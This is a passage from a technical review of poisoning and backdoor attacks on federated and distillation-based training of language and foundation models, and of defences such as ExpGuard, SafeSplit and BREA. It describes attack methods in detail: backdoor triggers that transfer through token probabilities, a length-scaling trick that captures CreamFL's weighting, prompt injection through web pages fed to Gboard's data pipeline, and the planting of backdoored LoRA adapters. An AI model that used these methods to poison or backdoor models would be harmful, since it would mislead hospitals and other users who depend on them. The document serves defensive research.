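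1. For each image, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most. Attackers who all push the same way tend to create such a direction.
2. It measures how far each client lies along that direction and combines the results over the whole public dataset into an outlier score $\sigma_i$.
3. It multiplies the client's weight by $e^{-\sigma_i}$ and carries the new weight into the next round.
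4. It averages the predictions using these weights.

If the nine attackers each score 2 points more than the honest clients, their combined share falls from 45% to 10% after one round and to 1.5% after two.

This calculation would take a lot of computation for millions of weights, but predictions are small. On CIFAR-100, it took about three seconds per round. A coordinate-wise median is less suitable because its result may not be a probability vector. For the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), it gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.9. The server could rescale the result, but Roux and colleagues exclude the method instead.

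Attackers can make their predictions harder to distinguish from honest ones, which weakens the attack against a plain mean but makes it more effective against ExpGuard.

Model outputs can also help a server that still collects weights. In *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), each client adjusts images of random noise until its model gives them high scores for each class. The client then sends the average logits for each class as a "fingerprint", which has 100 numbers if there are ten classes. Krum and related rules compare these fingerprints instead of millions of weights. On IID data, these versions withstood the same attacks as the original rules.

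However, each client computes its own fingerprint, so a Byzantine client could send a harmless fingerprint along with harmful weights. Tijani and colleagues leave forged fingerprints to future work. FedDistill avoids this problem because the server trains on the same predictions it inspects.

### From FedDistill to a foundation model

In Roux and colleagues' experiments, the server discards its model and trains a new one from scratch in every round. They couldn't reach high accuracy otherwise, probably because the clients' inaccurate early predictions did lasting damage. A company can't retrain a foundation model from scratch every round. Pre-trained weights might make the model more resistant to wrong labels, but the damage could also build up from round to round. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

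The public dataset was also clean, and the attackers could not change it. If a compromised foundation model generates the transfer dataset, honest clients may already have a backdoor before they make any predictions. Finding a suitable clean dataset can also be difficult. For CIFAR-100, Roux and colleagues used the clients' own training images as the public dataset because two alternatives gave poor accuracy.

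### Logits without a limit

The bound also depends on clients sending probabilities. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) studies systems that exchange raw logits, which can be any size. The attackers reorder the logits so that the lowest-scoring class gets the highest score, then multiply them all by a factor greater than 1.

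Yu and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits on three systems. DS-FL works like FedMD, except that it makes the average prediction more certain before clients train on it. In FedDF, the server averages the clients' weights and then distils. Accuracy fell substantially when 30% of the clients were malicious, but less in FedDF than in the other two. They attribute the smaller drop to FedDF's use of softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and to distillation on the server.

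Softmax helps much more if the server applies it to each client's logits *before* averaging, because each client then again has a limited share of the label and the $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$ bound applies. If the server averages first, the label is still a probability vector, but one client with huge logits can control it. The gradient error is then at most $\sqrt2\,C$, regardless of what fraction of the clients the attackers control.

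In Yu and colleagues' pseudo-code, both DS-FL and FedDF average first, so softmax alone can't explain why FedDF did better. The FedDF result is also hard to interpret because, in the pseudo-code, FedDF clients send weights and the server calculates the logits, so a client would have no logits to reorder.

Their defence groups the clients' average logits for each class and treats the largest group as honest. It gives other clients less weight the more the direction of their logits differs from that group's. When 30% of clients were attackers, this brought accuracy close to its normal level. The defence needs an honest majority whose predictions are alike, which was a safe assumption when the digits were divided evenly among clients. It also ignores the magnitude of a client's logits, so a server would still have to limit it.

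### Specialists among the clients

Limiting what each client can send doesn't guarantee that the federation stays accurate. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, tested 50 clients with non-IID data. The clients sent softmax outputs, which the server aggregated without training a large model of its own. Each client then trained on both its private data and the shared predictions. The attackers moved the top class to the bottom of each prediction and every other class up one place.

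On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 49.0% with 10% attackers, 44.8% with 20% and 39.6% with 30%. Simpler attacks worked almost as well. With 30% attackers, sending random numbers reduced accuracy to 40.7%, and sending only zeros reduced it to 41.2%. A server could easily reject the zeros because they don't add up to 1.

These losses are much larger than the three points that FedDistill lost to random labels with 45% attackers. This may be because the data were non-IID or because the clients trained their own models directly on the shared predictions. Differences in architecture gave no protection. In a test with three client architectures and 20% attackers, accuracy on house numbers fell from 58% to 47%.

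Specialised hospitals could be especially vulnerable. Suppose ten honest hospitals label a scan of a rare disease by assigning probabilities to three possible diagnoses. One specialist gives the right diagnosis 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The other nine hospitals have never seen the disease and give each diagnosis 1/3. On average, the right diagnosis then leads by only 0.085, so attackers need only 7.8% of the clients to flip the label. A single attacker who joins the ten makes up 9% of the clients and can therefore flip it alone.

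ExpGuard might make this worse. Because the specialist disagrees with the majority, it could look like an outlier, and its lower weight would carry over into later rounds. This is an inference, since Roux and colleagues tested only IID data.

Giving more weight to confident predictions would help the specialist. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) proposes a system that does this, FEDMOSAIC, and suggests that it may be at least as Byzantine-resilient as FedDistill, but leaves a formal analysis open. However, LMA and CPA attackers claim complete certainty, so a server that measures confidence from the clients' own predictions would give these attackers more weight.

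### Predictions over a large vocabulary

A language model predicts a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2. The $\sqrt2$ limit still holds because it doesn't depend on the number of classes. However, Roux and colleagues studied only classification, and the limit is less reassuring for text generation.

In text, honest clients' top prediction often has only a small lead over the next, because several words can continue a sentence equally well. If honest clients give two words average probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15, attackers who control 5% of the clients can reverse their order.

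A model that samples its words can produce a harmful one even if the attack never changes how the words rank by probability. Suppose attackers with a 10% share of the average put all their probability on one harmful word at each of 20 positions, and the server's model learns the average exactly. The harmful word then has a probability of at least 0.1 at each position, so the chance that it appears at least once is at least $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This is only a rough guide, because earlier words affect later ones in a real answer.

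The messages also become large. Full probabilities for 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each come to 6.4 billion numbers, nearly as many as the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Clients might send written answers instead, but the server can't average text. It would have to add the answers to its training data, where the attackers' answers would no longer be averaged with honest ones.

### Backdoors through distillation

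Roux and colleagues measured accuracy, not attack success rates. If the trigger is a bright square in the corner and no public scan has one, Byzantine clients can't label a scan with the trigger as "healthy". A semantic trigger may already appear in the public data, but the attackers would still have to outweigh the honest clients' predictions on those scans.

Language models can learn a backdoor without seeing the complete trigger during distillation. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger. They then distilled students from these teachers using ordinary instructions, without any backdoor examples. Some students trained on the teacher's written answers, others on its probabilities for each token. The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests, and the table shows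 how often the students refused them.

| Teacher and student | Student before distillation | Trained on written answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

The trigger in these results was a combination of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) introduced such triggers after finding that existing backdoors didn't reliably survive distillation. The full combination rarely appears in the transfer dataset, but its individual words are more common, and they change the teacher's probabilities enough for the student to learn from.

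Filtering the transfer dataset for poisoned examples would therefore not stop this attack. However, students that learned from probabilities on lists of numbers instead of ordinary instructions refused only 2% to 9% of triggered requests.

Each student had only one teacher, and it came from the same model family. In a federation, the server would average a malicious client's probabilities with those of honest clients, which would weaken the signal. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would still transfer after averaging. Written answers hardly passed on the backdoor here, but these teachers wrote normal answers to normal requests. Using written answers doesn't solve the problem, because a Byzantine client can send any text.

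Averaging honest teachers can also help the defender. *DROP* (2025) uses distillation to remove backdoors after ordinary weight-sharing rounds. The server filters out suspicious clients and trains a new model on the average logits of the rest, so that their consensus overwrites any remaining backdoor. This depends on the filter leaving mostly clean clients.

### Representations

Unlike probabilities, representations have no natural limit on their values. In CreamFL, clients send 512 numbers for each public image or text, and the server trains its larger image and text models to reproduce a weighted average of them. *Multimodal Federated Learning via Contrastive Representation Ensemble*, the paper that introduced CreamFL, mentions malicious representations as one reason for the weighting, but its experiments had no attackers. The weighting improved results over plain averaging on non-IID data,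 but *Toward Enhancing Representation Learning in Federated Multi-Task Settings* describes it as heuristic.

For a client's representation $i$ of an image, write $t_k$ for the server's representation of the matching text and $t_j$ for its representations of the other texts. The client's score is

$$s = \log\frac{\exp(i \cdot t_k)}{\sum_{j \ne k}\exp(i \cdot t_j)}$$

and a softmax turns the clients' scores into weights. The published equations don't limit the length of $i$. If there is only one other text, the score is exactly $i \cdot (t_k - t_j)$, so a representation ten times as long gets ten times the score.

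Suppose nine honest clients and one attacker each score 1, so the attacker has a weight of 10%. If the attacker makes its representation ten times as long, its score rises to 10 and its weight to 99.9%. The attacker then almost entirely determines the average, even though the weighting was supposed to filter out bad representations.

The server minimises the distance between its own representation and the average, and the gradient of that distance with respect to the server's output has length 1 however far away the average is. A very long representation therefore can't cause one enormous step, but it can determine the direction of every step. As with logits averaged before a softmax, the attackers' share of the clients no longer limits their influence.

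All this follows from the equations, not from an attack on a running system. A server could prevent the attack by scaling every representation to length 1 before scoring it. To get a large weight, an attacker would then have to send a representation that closely matches the correct text, which would reduce the harm it could do.

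## Joint training and split models

A company can improve its own foundation model and the hospitals' models in the same training run, as FedCoLLM and CrossLM do. A malicious hospital can then influence the foundation model, which helps train every other hospital's model. The FedCoLLM and CrossLM papers don't test any attacks, so the attack routes described here are inferences from the published algorithms, supported in places by attacks on similar systems.

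### FedCoLLM

Fan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Co-tuning Framework for Large and Small Language Models*, describe FedCoLLM, in which the server has a large language model and all clients have the same small one. The server also keeps a copy of the small model, which carries knowledge between the two sides. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends out a LoRA adapter for the small model.
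2. Each client trains the adapter on its private data and returns it.
3. The server averages the adapters under secure aggregation.
4. The server adds the average to its copy of the small model, then trains adapters for both models on a labelled transfer dataset. Each model learns from the labels and from the other model's predictions.

Write $F$ for the large model and $g$ for the small one. On an example $x$ with label $y$, they minimise

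$$L_{CE}(F(x), y) + \lambda D_{KL}(F(x), g(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{CE}(g(x), y) + \lambda D_{KL}(g(x), F(x))$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much they learn from each other.

In a test with four clients, LLaMa2-7B's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 39.5% to 67.1%. It reached 69.0% when Fan and colleagues trained it directly on the transfer dataset and all the clients' data. The clients' small models reached 57.7%, compared with 56.8% when trained by federated averaging without the large model.

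These results don't show how much of the large model's 27.6-point gain came from the clients. The model also trained on the labelled transfer dataset, and Fan and colleagues don't report its accuracy after training on that dataset alone. A backdoor would also have to pass from the clients to the large model, so it is equally unclear how likely one would be to succeed.

If a malicious hospital trains a backdoor into its adapter, averaging spreads it directly to the other hospitals, as in any federation that shares an adapter. The backdoor reaches the large model only if it affects the small model's predictions on the transfer dataset. If some examples in that dataset contain the trigger, the small model's predictions pull the large model towards the attacker's target, while the labels pull it towards the right answer.

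The backdoor might also transfer if no example contains the full trigger, as it did in Mansurov and colleagues' distillation experiments. Like those experiments, FedCoLLM uses probabilities, and Fan and colleagues paired models from the same family. However, FedCoLLM's large model is bigger than its teacher and also learns from correct labels, conditions that Mansurov and colleagues did not test.

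A backdoored foundation model would be a risk to the federation as well as to the company's other customers. Its adapter stays on the server from round to round, so the foundation model could transfer the backdoor to the small model again after the malicious hospital has left.

### A toy model of reinforcement

A simple calculation shows why repeated teaching matters. Let $s_t$ be a backdoor's strength after round $t$, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength). In each round, clean training removes a share $f$ of it, and reinforcement restores a share $r$ of what is missing:

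$$s_{t+1} = s_t - f s_t + r(1 - s_t)$$

The strength stops changing when the loss equals the gain, at $s = r/(f+r)$. With the invented values $f = 0.2$ and $r = 0.3$, it settles at 0.6 regardless of where it starts. A backdoor that starts at 1 falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 in the first three rounds, while one that starts at 0 rises to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.53. Without reinforcement, $r = 0$ and the strength falls from 1 to $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, in ten rounds. Li, Wu and Wang saw the same pattern when they poisoned the starting model and the distillation data separately.

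The term $r(1-s)$ describes a source that pushes towards full strength in every round, such as poisoned labels in the transfer dataset or a malicious client that keeps taking part. Two models that teach each other are a weaker source, because each can only pass on what it still has. Write $u_t$ for the backdoor's strength in the foundation model, and suppose each model moves a share $r$ of the way towards the other:

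$$s_{t+1} = s_t - f s_t + r(u_t - s_t), \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t + r(s_t - u_t)$$

If both start at 1, with the same $f$ and $r$ as before, the small model's backdoor is still at 0.34 after ten rounds and takes about 23 rounds to fall to 0.11. Joint training would therefore prolong a backdoor after the attacker leaves, but the backdoor would eventually disappear. It would fade faster if training on the transfer dataset's labels also weakened the backdoor in the foundation model, an effect this version leaves out.

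Neither version predicts an attack success rate. A model may give the attacker's answer every time once $s$ passes some threshold, and real values of $f$ and $r$ would change during training.

### CrossLM

CrossLM gives clients a different kind of influence. Deng, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Mutual Enhancement of Large and Small Language Models with Cross-Silo Knowledge Transfer*, use the clients' models to judge text that the server's model writes:

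1. Each client trains a small text classifier on its private data and uploads the whole classifier. The classifiers can have different architectures.
2. The server's language model writes examples for each label, such as "routine" or "urgent" clinical notes.
3. The uploaded classifier $S$ scores each text $x$ written for label $y$. The reward is $\rho = 2S(y|x) - 1$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2 gives −0.6.
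4. The language model trains to write texts with high rewards more often and texts with negative rewards less often. It also trains on the labelled texts themselves.
5. The classifier trains on the best 25% of the texts, ranked by reward and variety, and goes back to its client.

With four clients, Llama-7B's accuracy at classifying film reviews rose from 61.0% to 90.8%, and the average accuracy of the clients' classifiers rose from 70.6% to 88.0%. The share of reviews generated by Llama that matched their intended label rose from 65.8% to 80.8%, although this was measured using the clients' own classifiers.

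A classifier with an ordinary backdoor could poison the generated data without further effort from the attacker. Suppose its trigger is the phrase "as discussed" and its target is "routine". Notes without the phrase get sensible rewards, but a routine note with the phrase gets nearly 1 and an urgent one gets nearly −1. The language model would learn to use the phrase more in routine notes and avoid it in urgent ones. The next hospital's classifier would then train on texts in which the phrase predicts the label.

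The next hospital has some protection because its own classifier chooses which texts to train on. If the hospital is honest, its classifier gives a low score to an urgent note labelled "routine". It would keep a routine note that contains "as discussed", because the label is correct, but the association between the phrase and the label may stay weak, since the rest of the note already explains the label. The attacker also needs a phrase that the language model sometimes writes by itself, because the classifier can only reward text that the model has written.

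Byzantine clients could do more direct damage. The part of the loss that uses the reward is

$$L_g = -\rho\,\big(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the text's probabilities under the original and current language models. If a client's classifier gives every text a reward of −1, $L_g$ falls without limit as $p_{\text{new}}$ approaches zero. Deng and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its weight is only 0.05. Suppose a word had a probability of 0.9 and training removes it completely while keeping the other words in proportion. The penalty is then $0.05 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.12. The number of training steps would limit the damage, but the penalty would do little. A few labelled examples would expose this client, since its classifier gets nearly everything wrong. They would not expose a backdoored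 classifier.

Robust aggregation cannot be applied here, because the server trains the language model on each classifier as it arrives. The malicious classifier alone supplies the reward during its turn, and only hospitals that come later are exposed to the result. The server could instead wait for several classifiers and use their median reward. If four classifiers gave a text rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and −1, the median would be 0.75. This would work with mixed architectures, since every classifier outputs probabilities for the same labels, but the server would then have to wait for slow clients.

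### Backdoors in split learning

Researchers have measured backdoors in split learning, where clients also take turns. The U-shaped version divides the model as FedBERT does, with a head and a tail on the client and a backbone between them on the server. The client calculates the loss from its private labels, then passes its head and tail to the next client, which continues training them.

*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro et al., 2025) explains why defences from federated averaging don't carry over to split learning. If ten hospitals train in parallel, they all start from the same weights, so the server can compare their updates. In split learning they train in turn, each starting from the weights the previous one left, so even two hospitals with identical data would produce different updates. Checking for attackers only at the end of a round also wastes honest work, because if the third hospital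 planted a backdoor, the next seven have all trained on top of it.

SafeSplit therefore checks the backbone after each client's turn. With $N$ clients, the server stores the last $N$ states of the backbone and calculates two scores for each:

- The first converts the change in the backbone's weights to the frequency domain and keeps the low frequencies. The score is the total distance to the $N/2 + 1$ most similar changes.
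- The second measures how sharply the weights changed direction. It uses the change in the arctangent of each weight from one state to the next and again compares the result with the closest states.

A state passes if it is among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest on both scores. If the newest state fails, the server returns to the most recent one that passes, and the next client continues from there with the matching head and tail. The reasoning is that a backdoor conflicts with what the model learned from earlier clients, so planting one requires unusually large changes.

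The main tests had ten clients, two of them malicious.

| Data and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel pattern | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, pixel pattern | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pixel pattern | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
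| CIFAR-100, pixel pattern | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB, pixel pattern | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit also stopped attackers who knew the server's weights and trained their updates to keep the second score low. Their backdoor worked on 60% of triggered images without a defence and on none with SafeSplit.

These were all image models. The one closest to a foundation model had 67 million parameters and was pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. Rieger and colleagues suggest split language models as an application, but a success rate on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence about a text-generating backbone with billions of parameters.

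SafeSplit needs an honest majority, and it discards some honest clients' training even when nobody attacks. With ten clients, only six of the ten stored states can pass each test, so at least four always fail. If all clients are honest and alike, the newest state fails at least 40% of the time. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments, where clients drew most of their data from all classes. But states from a hospital with a rare speciality could fail almost every time, and the model would then learn almost nothing from that hospital.

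The scores also depend only on the backbone. Judging from the design, a malicious client could therefore send the server normal activations and gradients, then plant the backdoor in the head and tail before passing them on, using the same kind of mark as in offsite tuning. The backbone would look ordinary to the server.

In vertical split learning, the clients hold different information about the same people. One hospital might have a patient's scans and another that patient's blood tests. Each client sends an embedding (the output of its layers) to the server, which combines them to make a prediction. According to *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), earlier attacks planted backdoors either by poisoning a client's data or by altering the embeddings directly, in one case without changing any labels. *SecureSplit* (2026) tries to filter out poisoned embeddings before they influence the server's model.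 Because it compares examples, it relies on most of the training data being clean, whereas SafeSplit relies on most clients being honest.

Attacks from the server have had more mixed results. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two methods and concluded that split learning was highly resistant to them. Two years later, Rieger and colleagues recognized the server as a possible source of backdoors but excluded it from their threat model, arguing that a server is identifiable and has a reputation to protect. This argument doesn't cover an honest company whose foundation model has been compromised.

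### Secure aggregation or inspection

SafeSplit's server can inspect its own backbone after each turn, but FedCoLLM's server can't inspect any individual client's adapter because secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. Usually, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

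Take three hospitals with updates of 1, 2 and 10. The first two agree on 7, the first and third on 4, and the second and third on 3. They send

$$1+7+4 = 12, \qquad 2-7+3 = -2, \qquad 10-4-3 = 3$$

The total is correct at 13, but the outlier now looks like the most ordinary of the three. Krum, FLAME and the behavioural tests for adapters all need the individual updates. If FedCoLLM's server discarded every round with a bad average, a malicious hospital could block the training without being identified.

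In CrossLM, by contrast, the server receives each client's complete classifier and can test it separately, but the classifier may reveal something about the client's private data.

BREA, from So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, lets the server find outliers without seeing any update. It relies on the fact that Krum needs only the distances between updates:

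1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and hides it in a random polynomial, whose value at 0 is the update. It sends every other client the polynomial's value at a different point, called a share. Cryptographic commitments let the recipients check that the shares are consistent.
2. Each client calculates the squared distance between every pair of shares it has received and sends the results to the server.
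3. The server uses these results to reconstruct the true distances. An error-correcting code lets it recover them even if some clients lie.
4. The server runs multi-Krum on the distances and announces which clients it has selected.
5. The clients add up the selected clients' shares, and the server reconstructs the sum of those updates.

A small example shows how step 3 works. One hospital has an update of 1 and uses the polynomial $1 + 2z$. Another has an update of 4 and uses $4 + 5z$. The squared difference is $(3 + 3z)^2$, which is 36, 81 and 144 at the points 1, 2 and 3. Three clients report these values, and the server calculates the value at 0:

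$$3 \times 36 - 3 \times 81 + 144 = 9$$

This is the true squared distance between 1 and 4, although no client or server saw both updates. The real protocol does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the update.

In a test on MNIST, 12 of 40 clients sent random vectors. Federated averaging diverged, while BREA learned about as well as federated averaging did without attackers. Random vectors are a crude attack, and BREA inherits Krum's weaknesses against subtler ones, including backdoors. The convergence proof by So and colleagues also assumes IID data.

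BREA needs many clients. If $A$ clients are Byzantine, $D$ may drop out, $T$ may pool their shares to spy on others and the server selects $m$ updates, the number of clients $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge 2A + 1 + \max(m + 2,\ D + 2T)$$

In the MNIST test, with $A = 12$, $T = 7$ and $m = 13$, the right-hand side is exactly 40, and the guarantee holds with at most one dropout. A small federation would have difficulty meeting the condition. With one attacker, $T = 1$ and two selected updates, BREA needs seven clients, but Fan and colleagues tested FedCoLLM with four.

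The other burden is communication, because every client sends each of the others a share as long as its whole update. Adapters reduce this. The adapter for Fan and colleagues' small LLaMa2 model has 3.15 million numbers, so in a federation of 40, each client would send about 123 million numbers per round, plus the commitments. The full model has 1.3 billion numbers, more than ten times as many. Each client must also calculate 780 distances, and the server's communication grows with $N^3$, though a second version of BREA reduces this to $N^2$.

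With LoRA, BREA would compare the factors $B$ and $A$ instead of their product. Clients could multiply their shares of the factors first, but this doubles the degree of the polynomials. To decode the distances, the server would then need $N \ge 2A + D + 4T + 1$, or at least 53 clients with the settings from the MNIST test. This bound follows from So and colleagues' decoding rule, but they didn't study adapters.

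The server also learns more than it would under ordinary secure aggregation, because it sees the distance between every pair of updates. It could use those distances to infer, for example, that two hospitals have similar patients. The threat model used by So and colleagues also excludes collusion between the server and clients.

*ByzSecAgg* (2023) keeps the multi-Krum filter but calculates the distances using ramp secret sharing, which can make each share shorter than the original update. *ZORRO* (2025), a defence for split learning, moves the inspection to the clients. Each client checks its own update for signs of a backdoor in the frequency domain and gives the other clients a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly, without revealing the weights. A malicious client must either report a result that exposes it or fail to produce a valid proof, and a client that fails to produce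 one may be excluded from training.

ZORRO doesn't require most clients to be honest, which could suit a federation of only a few hospitals. But a valid proof only shows that the client ran the check, so a backdoor that the check can't detect would still get through.

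## How realistic the attack conditions are

In every experiment described so far, the attacker was already in place as a client, on the server or in the path of the server's queries. How easily a real attacker could reach one of these positions depends on which systems people run, where their foundation models come from and who the clients are.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, has a structure close to the one in question. Small language models on the phones predict the next word, and a much larger model on Google's side helps prepare them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, describe the process:

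1. Google starts with C4, a public collection of over 360 million texts from web pages. PaLM 2-S, a large language model, judges whether people would be likely to discuss each text's topic on their phones. About 17% of the data passes.
2. PaLM 2-S rewrites a fifth of the remaining texts as chat conversations.
3. It also writes conversations from scratch, for imaginary users of a given age who are messaging on a given day.
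4. The server trains a model with about 6 million weights on all this text. Phones then continue the training on what their users type, and the server averages their updates.

The prepared text raised the starting model's accuracy on American users' typing from 11.8% to 14.5%. Google estimated that about 13 million phones in the United States were available for the federated stage.

This is GPT-FL's arrangement applied to text, since the large model is used before the federated rounds begin. The closest attack experiments are therefore those that poisoned only the starting model, and their results differed on how quickly honest training removes a backdoor. They also stopped after 50 rounds, while Wu and colleagues' model needed about 600 to reach 17% accuracy. A backdoor in Gboard would have to survive much more honest training than any of these experiments tested.

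An outsider might be able to attack through the web texts. In step 2, PaLM 2-S reads an article together with the instruction to convert it into a conversation. Someone without access to Google's systems could put their own instructions in a web page, and the model would read them if the page was in C4 and passed the filter. This is an inference from the published prompts, which Wu and colleagues did not test against an attacker. Web pages were already a possible source of poisoned data before Google used a large model to process them, because *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes pre-training directly on C4.

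Google discloses several safeguards, including limiting the length of each phone's update and adding noise to the combined result. These two operations are meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about one user, but Sun and colleagues also tested them against backdoors. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) adds secure aggregation. In a Google blog post, *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that all Gboard language models trained on user data now have differential-privacy guarantees. They also mention software that detects personal information, safeguards on the models, and the possibility of inspecting synthetic data before training.

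The post presents these measures mainly as privacy protection and does not discuss poisoning. Inspection could still catch a crude attack, but software that searches for names and phone numbers would probably miss a trigger made of ordinary words. The privacy guarantee also depends on a trusted server, so it offers no protection if the server is the attacker.

### From the phones back to a larger model

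Gboard users also influence a larger model, though only indirectly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, generated sentences with typing and grammar mistakes to train Gemini Nano, a language model with billions of parameters, to correct them. Two small models score each corrected sentence by the average log-probability of its words. One, with score $S_p$, trained only on public text. The other, with score $S_f$, went through federated training on users' typing as well. The sentence then gets the weight

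$$w = 0.01 + 1.99\,\sigma(40.64\,S_f - 30.44\,S_p - 1.59)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Sentences that resemble what people type on their phones count for more when Gemini Nano trains.

This channel is narrow because a malicious phone cannot add any text and no sentence can have a weight above 2. Within those limits, however, the weight is very sensitive to $S_f$. If attackers made the federated model give every word of a sentence about 10% more probability, $S_f$ would rise by 0.1, which could raise the weight from 0.25 to 1.78. The synthetic data would still have to contain a harmful sentence for the attackers to promote. Google's pipeline also discards about 40% of examples because the large model fails to restore the original sentence after adding mistakes to it. That filter is meant for quality, and a harmful sentence with good grammar could pass it.

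### WeBank's software

FATE-LLM, software from the Chinese bank WeBank for federated training of large language models, is closer to the example of a company and three hospitals. Its aims, as described in 2023, include protecting the model owner's intellectual property and the clients' private data. However, the software's existence is only weak evidence that anyone has deployed such an arrangement.

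In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested the underlying platform, FATE, and three others: TensorFlow Federated, PySyft and PaddleFL. A single malicious client looked for neurons that honest training rarely changed and put its backdoor there, so that other clients' updates would not overwrite it. All four platforms were vulnerable. In tasks such as detecting retinal disease, the attack succeeded on over 90% of targeted inputs.

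These were ordinary federations that shared a full model, and the researchers ran them themselves. The result shows that using an established platform doesn't stop a backdoor by itself, but not how FATE-LLM would respond to poisoned data from its own server.

### How a foundation model could be compromised

An attacker may be able to compromise a foundation model by publishing a few hundred documents that its developers then collect as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

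With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

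The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller tests of other backdoors. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on this second backdoor.

It is less clear whether such backdoors last. After pre-training, developers train a model further to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive this. They describe earlier findings as inconclusive and say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also tested only simple behaviours, and their largest model, at 13 billion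 parameters, is small for a current foundation model.

In a federation, the server writes the queries, so the attacker would also have to guess a phrase that the server will use when it asks for synthetic data, or get the trigger into material that the model reads, such as Google's web articles. Google's published prompts make guessing easier. The model would then have to produce plausible training examples with the wrong labels, which is harder to plant than gibberish. None of Souly and colleagues' experiments covers this step.

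Their result suggests another way to read the attacks through synthetic data. In Li, Wu and Wang's FedMD experiments, about 500 poisoned examples out of 10,000 were enough. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage there too, 500 might also be enough in a dataset of a million, where random inspection would almost certainly miss them. Those experiments didn't test this, and the clients' small classifiers may behave differently from language models.

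### Adapters from public hubs

A company can also download a model adapter that already contains a backdoor. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, many from individual developers whom users cannot easily check. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that no authority certifies these adapters and reports that about 89% of those surveyed either had no published training data or had been trained directly on public datasets.

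An attacker doesn't need the original training data either. Chen and colleagues took six public adapters, including one for medical questions, and had a language model write suitable inputs for each. They recorded the adapter's answers, added triggers to some examples and trained a poisoned copy. They then merged the copy with the original, keeping the original's values where they mattered most for ordinary answers. An attacker could upload the result under a new name.

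Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how few poisoned examples it takes to backdoor an adapter. The adapter was trained to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text for a language model. Lelle added examples with a trigger and a false "benign" label to 546 clean ones. With ten poisoned examples the attack almost never worked, but with 25 it succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 96%. With a larger base model, 15 were enough. With a smaller adapter, the attack succeeded only 53% of the time at 25 examples.

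Scanning adapters for poisoning helps only if the scanner suits the base model. Lelle's weight-based test separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the first base model but did little better than chance on the larger one. Tests of the adapters' behaviour transferred better between models.

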